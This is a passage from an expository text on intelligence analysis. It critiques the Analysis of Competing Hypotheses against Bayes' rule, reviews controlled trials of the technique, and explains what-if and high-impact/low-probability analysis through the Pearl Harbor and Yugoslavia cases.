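Hypothesis B wins, although four of the five items fit A better. If each of those four is twice as probable under A as under B, the fifth is twice as probable under B as under A, and the items are independent, then together they favour A by eight to one (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 ÷ 2).

Heuer discounted positive ratings because most facts that fit a favourite theory also fit its rivals. That justifies ignoring a row in which every hypothesis gets a +2, but not one in which a single hypothesis gets a +2 and the others get 0, because that item distinguishes between them. Many analysts seem unwilling to ignore such evidence. In Dhami and colleagues' trial, most of those trained in ACH counted the positive ratings anyway.

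### Comparing the result with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the standard answer to how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds. If H1 has a 90% chance of being true and H2 has a 10% chance, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of H1. To take account of some evidence E, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing E if H1 is true divided by the probability of seeing it if H2 is true:

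new odds = old odds × P(E if H1 is true) / P(E if H2 is true)

The likelihood ratio also measures exactly how diagnostic the evidence is. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless for choosing between the two hypotheses, however well it fits both. The further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more diagnostic the evidence.

Now suppose that the evidence has a probability of 0.3 under H1 and 0.6 under H2. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.6, or one half, so the calculation is

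9 × 0.3/0.6 = 4.5

The evidence lowers the odds of H1 from 9:1 to 4.5:1, which gives H1 a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. H1 is still much more likely to be true than false.

An analyst using ACH might mark this item as inconsistent with H1 and consistent with H2. H1 would then score −1 and H2 would score 0, so H2 would rank first. Under Bayes' rule, putting H2 ahead would take four independent items of the same strength, since three would still leave H1 favored by 1.125 to 1. The analyst might instead decide that something with a 30% chance of happening is hardly inconsistent with H1, and rate the item neutral for both. She would then delete it in step 4 and lose evidence that favors H2.

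Counting negatives gives the same ranking as Bayes' rule when four conditions hold. The hypotheses must start out equally likely, the items must be independent, each item must be equally probable under all the hypotheses it isn't marked against, and every −1 must reduce the probability by the same factor. If each −1 halves the probability, −2 cuts it to a quarter and −3 to an eighth, so the hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most probable. Dhami and colleagues note that ACH will depart from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses are much likelier than others at the outset.

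The two methods can also agree when these conditions don't hold. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, work through a case in which an analyst has to decide whether a graffiti suspect is a street artist or a gang member. A background check gives a 75% chance that he is a street artist. An informant who is right 55% of the time says the same, but one who is right 95% of the time says that he belongs to a gang. The odds that he is a street artist are

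(0.75/0.25) × (0.55/0.45) × (0.05/0.95) = 0.19

which is a probability of about 16%. In their sample ACH matrix for the case, the gang member hypothesis scores −2.5 and the street artist hypothesis scores −4, so the gang member wins there too. But nobody could get from −2.5 and −4 to the 84% chance that the suspect is in a gang, and a police chief deciding what to do would want to know it.

### Other faults in the design

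ACH doesn't define "consistent", so one analyst may rate the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Karvetski and Mandel add that others may judge how well the two seem to match. The choice can change a rating from −1 to +1. Very few cults make sarin, so an analyst who asks whether a cult attacking the subway would be expected to use it could reasonably put −1. But if even fewer gangs and political movements make sarin, an analyst who asks whether its use points towards a cult could reasonably put +1.

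The eight steps don't include base rates either. An analyst can add one as a row of evidence, but the ratings are too coarse to reflect its size. In the earlier example of the American pilot over Vietnam, his report is inconsistent with a Vietnamese attacker and the base rate is inconsistent with a Cambodian one, so the hypotheses tie at −1 each. The tie happens to be close to the correct answer, a 41% chance that the attacker was Cambodian. If only one fighter in a hundred were Cambodian, the correct figure would fall to about 4%, but the matrix would probably still show a tie, or at most −1 for Vietnamese against −2 for Cambodian.

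Related items are another problem, because the analyst gives each one its own row. If two newspapers print the same police leak, she may count it twice. Bayes' rule doesn't prevent this by itself. In the case that began at 90% and 10%, entering the same report twice would bring H1 down to 69% when the right figure is 82%. She can avoid the mistake by asking how probable the second report is given that she has already seen the first. If it is a copy, it is equally probable under both hypotheses and doesn't change their probabilities.

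The preference for negative evidence resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which tests can refute a theory but never prove it. That account fits universal claims, such as "all swans are white" or the rule in Wason's number puzzle. But "a cult attacked the subway" is a claim about a single event. Few reports could rule it out completely, since the report might be wrong, and some evidence, such as a confession or a laboratory full of sarin, would strongly support it.

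Choosing the hypothesis with the least evidence against it also favours hypotheses that can explain anything. Suppose somebody suggests that a foreign intelligence service staged the attack to frame Aum Shinrikyo. A foreign service would have chemists, would stay silent, and could have arranged the deaths in Matsumoto as preparation. This hypothesis gets no negative ratings, so it scores 0 and beats the cult hypothesis, which scores −1. Heuer's advice to keep deception on the list until something disproves it makes this more likely. With Bayes' rule, the analyst would have to say at the start how likely such a plot was, and a low enough starting probability would keep it near the bottom of the list.

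### Repairs and what they cost

The easiest fix is to define consistency. The British defence ministry's handbook tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which is the probability that Bayes' rule uses. As Dhami and colleagues describe it, the analyst then gives a score from 0 (less than 10% likely) to 4 (more than 75%) and adds up the scores for each hypothesis. But if the items of evidence are independent, the analyst should multiply their probabilities. Suppose two items have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.02 under one hypothesis, and 0.2 each under another. The first hypothesis scores 4 + 0 = 4 and the second scores 1 + 1 = 2, but the products are 0.016 and 0.04, so the evidence favours the second by 2.5 to 1.

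Other versions of ACH give more weight to better evidence. In the one Dhami and colleagues describe, a "highly inconsistent" rating counts for 1.4 points if the evidence has low credibility and 2.8 if it has high credibility. Karvetski and Mandel based their scoring on a program from the Palo Alto Research Center that also takes account of relevance. There the same rating counts for between 1 and 4 points. Because the two versions weight evidence differently, switching between them could change an analyst's ranking of the hypotheses. The extra ratings also take time, and evidence that supports a hypothesis still doesn't affect its score.

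A full Bayesian version replaces each rating with a probability. Heuer mentioned this option in step 3 but did not combine the probabilities with base rates. The Bayesian version needs only one more entry per hypothesis than the ordinary matrix, a starting probability. But choosing a probability such as 30% is harder than writing "inconsistent", and colleagues may argue about the starting probabilities. Dhami and colleagues recommend considering Bayesian methods but acknowledge that analysts may need software to help.

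Precise-looking numbers carry their own risk. *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026) warns that simplified models tend to produce extreme likelihood ratios when they leave out the chance that the data are unreliable or that the model is wrong. A worked case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a report has a probability of 0.5 under H2 and 0.0005 under H1, so that it favours H2 by 1,000 to 1. Now allow a 5% chance that the source is a fabricator who would have made the same report with probability 0.5 whatever the truth. The probability under H2 is still 0.5, but under H1 it becomes

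0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0255

and the ratio drops to about 20 to 1. Analysts can build this kind of doubt into the calculation for every item, but they then have to estimate how far to trust each source, and these estimates are subjective too.

Bayesian networks can handle related evidence. A network is a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each event, so it can show that two newspaper stories both depend on one police leak. Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005), in *Extending Heuer’s Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, represented a problem laid out for ACH as a network and compared the results. The tables grow quickly. If a report depends on which of four hypotheses is true and on two yes-or-no questions, such as whether the source had access and whether he is honest, the analyst needs 4 ×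 2 × 2 = 16 probabilities for that report alone. Few analysts know how to build such a network. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020), in *BARD*, offer a structured procedure for building one as a group, but the group must be assembled and trained.

Some proposals keep more of the original technique. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) still emphasises finding conflicts, as ACH does, but replaces the matrix with a formal map of arguments, in which the analyst can record why she thinks an item of evidence conflicts with a hypothesis. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) adds explicit conditions for when an analyst should commit to an explanation and when she should leave the question open. ACH leaves that decision to her judgement, and the explicit conditions still require someone to choose a threshold.

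An analyst with one afternoon could use the matrix to find the two or three most diagnostic items, then apply Bayes' rule only to those. Heuer noticed that analysts who complete a matrix often find that their judgement rests on very few items. For Tokyo, the analyst would estimate a starting probability for each of the four hypotheses and perhaps a dozen likelihoods, and the newspaper reports about Aum Shinrikyo would now affect the result.

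## Experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses

ACH's scoring rule can rank hypotheses wrongly, but analysts may still do better with ACH than with no method. Researchers have run a handful of controlled trials since 2000 to test this, most of them small. Some measured confirmation bias, while others measured how accurate or coherent people's probabilities were.

### The first two trials

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, ran the earliest trial at US military intelligence centres, and the Joint Military Intelligence College published it in January 2000. Analysts worked on two problems, with or without structured hypothesis testing. Artner and colleagues describe a marked gain in accuracy on one problem and little effect on the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) presented Folker's paper as finding a significant advantage for ACH,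 which is true of only one of the problems. With only two problems, nobody can tell whether ACH suits some kinds of question or whether the gain was luck.

Folker's problems each had fewer than 20 items of evidence. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) aimed for a task closer to real intelligence work. The same trial appeared again in a journal in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author. The researchers asked 24 employees of a large research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, to explain an explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. The Navy had considered three explanations: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device to kill himself and others.

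Everyone read 60 items of evidence in four batches of 15. After each batch, they divided 100 points among the three explanations to show how confident they were in each. The 12 people using ACH rated every item in a matrix as they read it, and the other 12 filled in the matrix only at the end. Cheikes and colleagues arranged the evidence so that the first half favoured ramming and the gun captain, while the full set, in their judgement, favoured friction. A participant who clung to a first impression would therefore miss the best-supported explanation.

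Both groups ended up preferring the ramming explanation. The friction explanation ended with an average of 32 points among people using ACH and 29 among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To measure confirmation bias, the researchers checked whether people who were confident in an explanation went on to rate the next batch of evidence as more favourable to it. They expressed this as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, too close to tell apart. The picture changed when they separated people by experience:

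| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Had worked as intelligence analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| Had not | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

ACH seemed to greatly reduce confirmation bias, but only among people who had never been analysts. This is the best evidence that ACH does what Heuer designed it to do, but it comes from comparing seven people with five, and the researchers had not recruited people with this comparison in mind.

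The reported p-value for the difference among inexperienced participants was below 0.001. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. But the calculation used nine correlations per group and counted each person in all nine, so it treated seven people as 63 observations. One person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger than the p-value suggests.

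ACH also made people's misreadings of evidence less one-sided, but no less frequent. These were cases where someone rated an item as supporting or contradicting an explanation that the researchers thought it had nothing to do with. In the last three batches, people using ACH did this 101 times, and 53 of those misreadings favoured the explanation in question. People not using ACH did it 78 times, and 61 favoured the explanation.

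The trial could not measure accuracy, because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion.

### Fifty British analysts

The most detailed trial gave 50 analysts a problem with a known answer. A 2018 paper on this trial covers the analysts' probabilities, and another by Dhami and colleagues covers how they reached their conclusions. Reviewers who treat the papers as separate trials would count the same 50 people twice.

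All 50 were on a training course at a British intelligence organisation and had worked as analysts for an average of 14 months. The researchers chose half of them at random to take the organisation's usual half-day class in ACH before the test, and the rest took it afterwards. The trained group worked through the eight steps on a prepared response sheet. The control group could use any method, but the researchers told them to consider the likelihood of every hypothesis, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. ACH is meant to instil some of the same habits, so the trial compared it with a short set of reminders, which is a harder test than comparing it with unaided intuition.

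The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and whether he had a job. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. For example, the man was under 40 and used social media, and in the Acanda tribe 10% were under 40 and 75% used social media. The scenario said that he had taken a truth serum, to remove any doubt about his honesty.

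The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule, treating the 12 facts as independent. Dividing each correct probability by the tribe's share of the population shows how far the facts raised or lowered it:

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 1.5 |
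| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 0.7 |

The facts about the man fit Acanda and Conda almost equally well. Conda is much more probable only because there are six times as many Conda as Acanda, so an analyst who ignored the population shares would have trouble choosing between the two.

#### Accuracy and coherence

On average, the ACH group's probabilities were 26 percentage points from the correct ones, compared with 21 points for the control group. The p-value was 0.14, so the difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it.

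Both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored all the information and wrote 25% for each tribe would have had an average error of

(17 + 10 + 21 + 6) / 4 = 13.5 points

and one who simply copied down the population shares would have been only 9.5 points out.

Much of the error came from incoherence. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it (p = 0.13). This is known as the unpacking effect, and it disappeared when the analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly tribe or a hostile one. Both groups then gave totals close to 100%. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four answers to add up to 100%, the gap in accuracy between the groups almost vanished, which suggests that the ACH group's larger error came mostly from its inflated totals.

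The ACH group did no better at ranking the hypotheses, which defenders of ACH could call a fairer test than exact probabilities. The average correlation between an analyst's ranking and the correct one was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without. Nine of the 25 ACH users named Conda as the most likely tribe, as did 8 of the 24 control analysts who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six in each group.

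Analysts who used ACH were clearly better at judging how useful each of the 12 facts was. The researchers compared the analysts' ratings with how much each fact actually improves the chance of naming the right tribe. The average correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it supports Heuer's claim that working across the rows of a matrix helps analysts see which evidence is diagnostic.

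The ACH users did not turn this knowledge into better answers. In the control group, analysts who were better at judging the usefulness of evidence also had smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42). In the ACH group there was almost no such relationship (−0.10). The researchers speculated that this may be because analysts using ACH examine each item carefully but then combine the items with only a crude sum. They had not predicted the result and wanted somebody to replicate it.

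#### How the analysts worked

Dhami and colleagues recorded what each analyst had done, based on their written work. Some of the control group's totals are below 25 because their notes did not always show enough to judge.

| What the analyst did | ACH | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion would survive a changed assumption | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
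| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Rated the evidence by a consistent standard | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Gave a conclusion that matched the preceding analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Put all four tribes in the right order | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |

The ACH group did better on the first three rows. Its response sheet asked for all three, so these results mainly show that many analysts follow written instructions. Such instructions have some value, because only one person in the control group checked the conclusion without being prompted.

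The most worrying result is that nearly all the ACH users left out the population shares, which were the base rates, while about half of the control group used them. The eight steps of ACH don't include base rates, and this seems to have led some analysts to leave out information they would otherwise have used.

The inconsistent ratings matter because small differences in standards can reverse an ACH ranking. Suppose two analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three count more strongly against hypothesis B. Both rate each of the five items −1, so A totals −5. The first analyst uses −2 freely, rates the other three items −2 and ranks A first, because B totals −6. The second saves −2 for extreme cases, rates those three items −1 and ranks B first, because B totals only −3.

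The ACH users also departed from the technique. Only 5 of the 25 followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence, while 19 counted both supporting and inconsistent evidence and one counted only supporting evidence. In the control group, 16 analysts drew a matrix unprompted, and most of those who scored the evidence also counted both kinds. The two groups therefore worked more alike than their labels imply, which would have hidden some of any benefit or harm from following ACH exactly.

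Few of the untrained analysts showed the bias that ACH is meant to correct. Dhami and colleagues could examine the scoring of 20 of them, and only 4 relied on supporting evidence alone.

### Later trials

Real intelligence reports rarely give exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel used vaguer evidence in their trial, which included the graffiti case described earlier. A background check might say that a suspect was "likely" to be a street artist, and informants had NATO's letter and number grades for reliability and credibility. The 227 participants were Canadian graduates recruited online. The ACH group learned the technique from one slide and on-screen instructions.

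Before seeing any cases, participants said what probability each phrase or grade meant to them. The researchers could then apply Bayes' rule to each person's own numbers to test whether that person's conclusions followed from their reading of the evidence. They could not test accuracy, because the fictional suspects had no true identity.

ACH made no detectable difference on most measures. With or without it, participants' probabilities were about 31 points from what Bayes' rule implied, and their probabilities for the two possibilities added up to more than 100%. Both groups were also too cautious. The probabilities implied by Bayes' rule were on average 33 points from 50–50, but participants' were only 13 points from it, even after the researchers adjusted them to add up to 100%.

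The trial also measured noise directly. Its six cases formed three pairs, and the cases in each pair were identical except that "street artist" and "gang member" changed places. A perfectly consistent person would swap the two probabilities as well. People's answers to matching questions differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 points without it (p = 0.051). The difference is small and just misses the usual threshold for significance, but it is in the direction that Chang and his colleagues feared.

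ACH users also gave weight to evidence that should have had none. Evidence they had rated as no better than a coin toss had about 30% as much effect on their matrix scores as evidence they considered certain. ACH may not have caused this, because the control group did not fill in matrices and people who don't use ACH might also give such evidence some weight.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) tested ACH and a procedure based on Bayes' rule, and found that neither improved accuracy. The Bayesian result suggests that replacing ACH's ratings with probabilities may not repair it, since better arithmetic does not help much if people still misjudge the inputs.

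Participants in that experiment played the part of analysts and judged the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Karvetski and Mandel report that the participants' answers became less coherent. Participants also tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so more often when the duplication was easier to see.

Martha Whitesmith tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, using the version that the British government's Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff and a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons. As Karvetski and Mandel note, she found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. Whether people suspected deception had the largest effect on how much they trusted a piece of information.

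In 2020, Maegherman and colleagues tested ACH on 191 law students in the Netherlands. Some students were trained in ACH, and the rest received general information about cognitive bias. They all read about a suspect who seemed guilty, then chose what further evidence to collect. Both groups chose more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him, and both lowered their estimates of his guilt by the end. Neither group showed much confirmation bias, so the experiment was a weak test of whether ACH reduces it. Only about a third of the students trained in ACH reported using the matrix.

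Some of the researchers behind the British trial later tested the layout of the matrix by giving 161 staff and students at a British university the same ratings in one of three forms: an ACH matrix with hypotheses in columns (the standard layout), one with hypotheses in rows, or plain text. People who saw the hypotheses in rows were the least likely to choose the hypothesis with the most supporting evidence when the evidence against it should have deterred them. The standard layout had no such advantage. Putting hypotheses in rows takes no extra work, but nobody has shown that it helps analysts who have to produce their own ratings.

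The same researchers gave 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets several of these completed matrices. About 66% weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on evidence against, as ACH requires. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their conclusion when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with a third of those who relied only on evidence against. This suggests analysts are less prone to confirmation bias than Heuer feared. But the researchers had already put the evidence in a matrix and marked each item as consistent or inconsistent, which removed many opportunities for bias.

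### Whether the trials were fair to ACH

The small samples are a serious weakness. With 25 people in each group, a trial has only about a 40% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, meaning one equal to half the normal spread between individuals. Whitesmith calculated that her chance of detecting an effect of that size was about 45%. Either trial could easily have missed a real and worthwhile benefit. Karvetski and Mandel, however, had 227 participants. If they divided them about evenly, they would almost certainly have detected a medium-sized improvement in coherence, at least among graduates new to the technique.

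It is harder to judge whether results from artificial tasks apply to real analysis. Dhami and colleagues argue that ACH should have worked better on their clear, simple problem than on a real one, where the evidence may be incomplete or deceptive. They see no reason to expect it to help with real problems if it doesn't help with a clear one.

That reply goes too far. The tribe task gave everyone four hypotheses and 12 facts on paper, so a matrix could do less to ease the load on memory, which was one of Heuer's reasons for using it. The task also supplied the complete list of hypotheses, so ACH could not help analysts think of one they had missed. The CIA claimed a benefit from ACH specifically for questions with a large amount of data. The USS Iowa study, with its 60 items, came closest to testing that claim, and its results were mixed. The trials have therefore not ruled out a benefit on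 large, messy problems, but ACH's promoters have not demonstrated one either.

Analysts also tend to work in groups, while people in nearly all the trials worked alone. Heuer thought a shared matrix would help colleagues find exactly where they disagreed. Dhami and colleagues describe one experiment on groups using ACH, by Convertino and others in 2008, with nine groups of three students. The groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger when the members started with similar beliefs. But every group used ACH, so the experiment is better evidence about choosing people with different views than about the technique.

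There is also little evidence for transparency, the benefit that Gustafson and other defenders emphasise. Murukannaiah and colleagues trained 20 students in either ordinary ACH or a version that prompted them to write down their premises and answer critical questions. The students given the prompts stated their assumptions more explicitly and reasoned in a more repeatable way, which suggests that the ordinary matrix leaves out information a reviewer would want. In the British trial, 9 of the 25 ACH users gave a final conclusion that didn't match their matrix, so a supervisor who checked only the matrix would have misunderstood how they reached it. No trial has measured whether readers catch more mistakes when they have a matrix to inspect.

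Heuer and Pherson's complaint about poorly trained subjects applies strongly to the online trial, where people had one slide of explanation. It applies less to the British trial, in which an intelligence organisation gave its own analysts its normal training. That trial is a fair test of what such training achieves, though it is weaker evidence of what an expert could do with ACH. More training might not persuade analysts to follow every step. Trent, Voshell and Patterson found in 2007 that army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

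Short courses can sometimes change how analysts reason. In an earlier study that Karvetski and Mandel describe, Mandel gave analysts eight problems, each with two possible answers. Only 53% consistently chose the answer they had rated more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning with tree diagrams, 83% did. A half-day class may therefore be long enough to help, although choosing the answer one has already rated more probable is easier than weighing 12 pieces of evidence.

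Karvetski and Mandel suggest that ACH could help weak analysts but distract strong ones from thinking about the problem itself. The USS Iowa study fits this idea, since only the people without experience seemed to benefit. A trial of this idea would have to measure people's skill before teaching them ACH, and would need far more than 24 people.

### Whether ACH does harm

A trial that fails to find a benefit hasn't shown that the technique is useless, let alone harmful. Writers on ACH sometimes confuse these claims. Karvetski and Mandel, for example, summarise the British trial by saying that analysts using ACH were less coherent and marginally less accurate. That accurately describes the 50 people in the trial, but the p-values on the main comparisons were 0.13 and 0.14, so a repeat of the trial with other analysts could well find the opposite.

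The stronger evidence of harm is about how analysts work. In the British trial, analysts using ACH were less likely to use base rates (p = 0.002), gave less consistent ratings (p = 0.003), and more often reached conclusions that did not match their analysis (p = 0.007). Dhami and colleagues made many comparisons, and some would probably fall below 0.05 by chance, but three results this strong are unlikely to be flukes. The base-rate result is especially believable because the design of ACH explains it. The other two depend on only 9 and 16 control analysts whose work was clear enough to assess, and those analysts may have been more orderly than the rest.

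None of this made the ACH users noticeably worse at picking the right tribe, perhaps because both groups' accuracy was so close to chance. The harm would be greater when one hypothesis starts out much more likely than the others and the analyst fails to say so.

In *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), John Wilcox and Mandel identified six experiments and concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might be useful. Mandel had worked on three of the trials described here, so he was partly reviewing his own research. The trials by Whitesmith and by Maegherman and colleagues, who worked separately from him, also found no benefit.

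Wilcox and Mandel advise intelligence organisations not to make training in ACH, or its use, compulsory. This advice doesn't depend on proof that ACH does harm, because a full matrix takes hours that analysts could spend on other work, and an agency that demands one needs some evidence that it improves the result. The case for discouraging analysts who choose to use ACH is weaker. The British results suggest that they could keep the part that seems to help, comparing each item of evidence with every hypothesis, as long as they write down the base rates first and don't decide the answer by adding up the minuses.

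## What-if and high-impact/low-probability analysis

High-impact/low-probability analysis and what-if analysis deal with events that haven't happened and that most analysts think never will. Analysts use ACH to explain evidence they already have, but for these events there may be almost no evidence to put in a matrix. The analyst therefore writes an account of how the event could come about and lists the signs that would show it beginning.

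The two techniques differ mainly in where the analyst starts. In a high-impact/low-probability analysis, she first describes the event's potential effects, which are the reason for studying something unlikely. In a what-if analysis, she takes the event's importance for granted, assumes it has happened, and explains how it came about.

In its 2009 primer, the CIA recommends high-impact/low-probability analysis when analysts and officials agree that an event is unlikely but have hardly thought about its consequences. It recommends what-if analysis for challenging a confident forecast, especially one that rests on thin information or untested assumptions. Roughly, high-impact/low-probability analysis suits readers who don't see why an event would matter, while what-if analysis suits readers who think it couldn't happen.

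### High-impact/low-probability analysis and Pearl Harbor

The primer's procedure for high-impact/low-probability analysis has six steps:

1. Define the outcome clearly, including why it would matter.
2. Work out one or more plausible paths to it, as precisely as possible.
3. Add triggers where they fit, such as a natural disaster, a leader's sudden illness or an economic shock.
4. Brainstorm with people of varied experience, who may think of triggers the regular analysts would miss.
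5. For each path, list indicators that would show events starting to go that way.
6. Identify what could prevent a bad outcome or encourage a good one.

The analyst does not estimate how likely the event is in any of these steps. She starts with a general belief that it is unlikely, and the procedure doesn't require her to say whether that means one chance in six or one in a million.

War with Japan in 1941 shows why this matters. On 27 November, ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Stanley Hornbeck, who advised the Secretary of State on the Far East, wrote down the odds he would offer in a bet. Odds of five to one against an event give it one chance in six, so his bets convert to probabilities like this:

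| War with Japan by | Odds against | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 1941 | 5 to 1 | 1/6 = 17% |
| 15 January 1942 | 3 to 1 | 1/4 = 25% |
| 1 March 1942 | Even | 1/2 = 50% |

Hornbeck concluded that the country was not on the immediate verge of war. But his own odds implied a 17% chance of war in the next 18 days and only 8 percentage points more in the 31 days after that. The average daily risk was therefore more than three times as high before 15 December as in the following month. He probably didn't intend round betting odds to be analyzed this precisely. Still, a commander who read "17% by mid-December" might have acted differently from one who read that war was not imminent.

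How much to spend on a precaution depends on how small the probability of the loss is. A precaution that would prevent the loss completely is worth buying, on average, if it costs less than the probability multiplied by the loss. Many people would call both a 17% chance and a one-in-10,000 chance "unlikely", but the first justifies spending up to about a sixth of the loss and the second only up to a ten-thousandth.

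Hornbeck was estimating the chance of war, and an attack on Hawaii was a narrower possibility. On the same day, the heads of the Army and Navy sent Roosevelt a *Memorandum for the President* (1941) listing six places that Japan might attack if negotiations failed: the Burma Road, Thailand, Malaya, the Netherlands East Indies, the Philippines and the Russian Maritime Provinces. Hawaii was not on the list. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* (1941) records that two days later Cordell Hull told the British ambassador it would be a serious mistake to make plans without allowing for a sudden Japanese move "with every possible element of surprise". So senior officials expected war, and even a surprise move, but they expected it somewhere other than Hawaii.

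A high-impact/low-probability analysis might have helped at step 1. "War with Japan" is too broad to define an outcome, because a landing in Thailand and an attack on the fleet would have very different consequences. "Carrier aircraft disable the Pacific Fleet's battleships in harbour" is precise enough. It could happen in a few steps if talks failed, Japan decided to seize the oil of the East Indies, and it attacked the fleet first to prevent interference. There was also a recent precedent, since British carrier aircraft had crippled Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto in November 1940.

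The usual objection was that Japan would avoid all-out war with a stronger country. The CIA's primer lists this among historical assumptions that nobody challenged, and notes that American superiority could also be a reason to attack. If that superiority was only going to grow, Japan might see an early attack as its best chance.

Choosing indicators is harder. By early December, American naval intelligence had lost track of Japan's main carriers, which had stopped transmitting. Carriers had gone quiet before while in home waters, so their silence didn't necessarily signal an attack. A better indicator was a September message in which Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. American codebreakers translated it in October. That information would clearly be useful to an attacker, although spies also collect details that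 nobody ever uses. Picking out the right message is much easier today than it was for people reading hundreds of others at the time.

### What-if analysis and Yugoslavia

A what-if analysis begins with a clear statement of the conventional view. The analyst then picks an alternative that is too important to dismiss and goes through these steps from the primer:

1. Assume that the alternative has happened.
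2. Choose triggering events that could have started it.
3. Build a chain of argument, based on logic as much as evidence, to explain the outcome.
4. Think backwards from the event, specifying what must have happened at each stage.
5. Look for other plausible paths, since there will usually be more than one.
6. List indicators for each path.
7. Consider the good and bad consequences of each path.
8. Check the indicators regularly.

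What-if analysis differs from ordinary speculation because the analyst reasons backwards from the event. An analyst who reasons forwards from today stops when the next step towards the event seems unlikely. If she starts from the event, she has to find whatever would have made that step possible. A premortem is similar, but the group assumes that its own plan or judgement has failed.

The unlikely event can also be a good one. In October 1990, a National Intelligence Estimate predicted that Yugoslavia's federal system would be gone within a year and that the country would probably break up within two. Because the forecast was so grim, the neglected alternative was that Yugoslavia would hold together.

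An analyst could have supposed that Yugoslavia was still one country in late 1992 and worked backwards from there. The republics would have had to agree on a looser union, with Slovenia and Croatia putting off secession and Serbia accepting a weaker central government. Their leaders would have needed a reason to compromise, such as an economic recovery under the federal prime minister, Ante Marković, whose reforms had brought hyperinflation under control and made him popular.

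If events were following this path, she would see federal elections take place, the republics keep paying into the federal budget, and each republic let the others take their turn heading the collective presidency. In reality, the elections never took place. In May 1991 Serbia and its allies blocked the Croatian member from taking his turn as president, and Slovenia and Croatia declared independence the following month.

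The hopeful path would therefore have been useful even though the hope was misplaced, because officials could have used its indicators to decide when to give it up. An estimate that lists only signs of break-up encourages readers to look for confirmation, as Wason's subjects did with their number sequences. But the 1990 estimate was a conventional forecast, and it was right. This illustration was built with hindsight and isn't evidence that what-if analysis makes forecasts more accurate.

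### Turning a path into indicators

To get indicators from a path, the analyst asks what an outsider could see at each stage. For example, in an article for the Army War College, Nate Huber (2025), a former supervisory intelligence analyst at the FBI, supposes that terrorists have carried out an attack with carfentanil, an extremely potent opioid whose legal use is tranquillising very large animals. He had no information that anyone was planning this, and thought drug cartels would have a strong interest in preventing it because of the response it would provoke.

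Huber sorts the possible attackers by how well organised and how technically skilled they are, which gives four scenarios:

| | Well organised | Less organised |
|---|---|---|
| **Highly skilled** | Large purchases of the drug or its ingredients; purchases of laboratory equipment; several people watching several sites | A person with relevant technical training; otherwise very few signs |
| **Less skilled** | Online purchases; attackers with symptoms of exposure; careless security | Purchases online or on the street; accidental self-poisoning; otherwise few signs |

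The grid makes it harder to think only about a large, well-run plot like one in a film. But it also replaces much of the technique, because Huber describes four types of attacker and what each might do without tracing any attack back through the stages that led to it. His method is closer to what the CIA's primer calls alternative futures analysis, where the analyst builds scenarios from the main uncertainties. An analyst working backwards would have to explain where the attackers got the drug, who taught them to handle it, and why they chose it over an easier weapon, and each answer could suggest further indicators.

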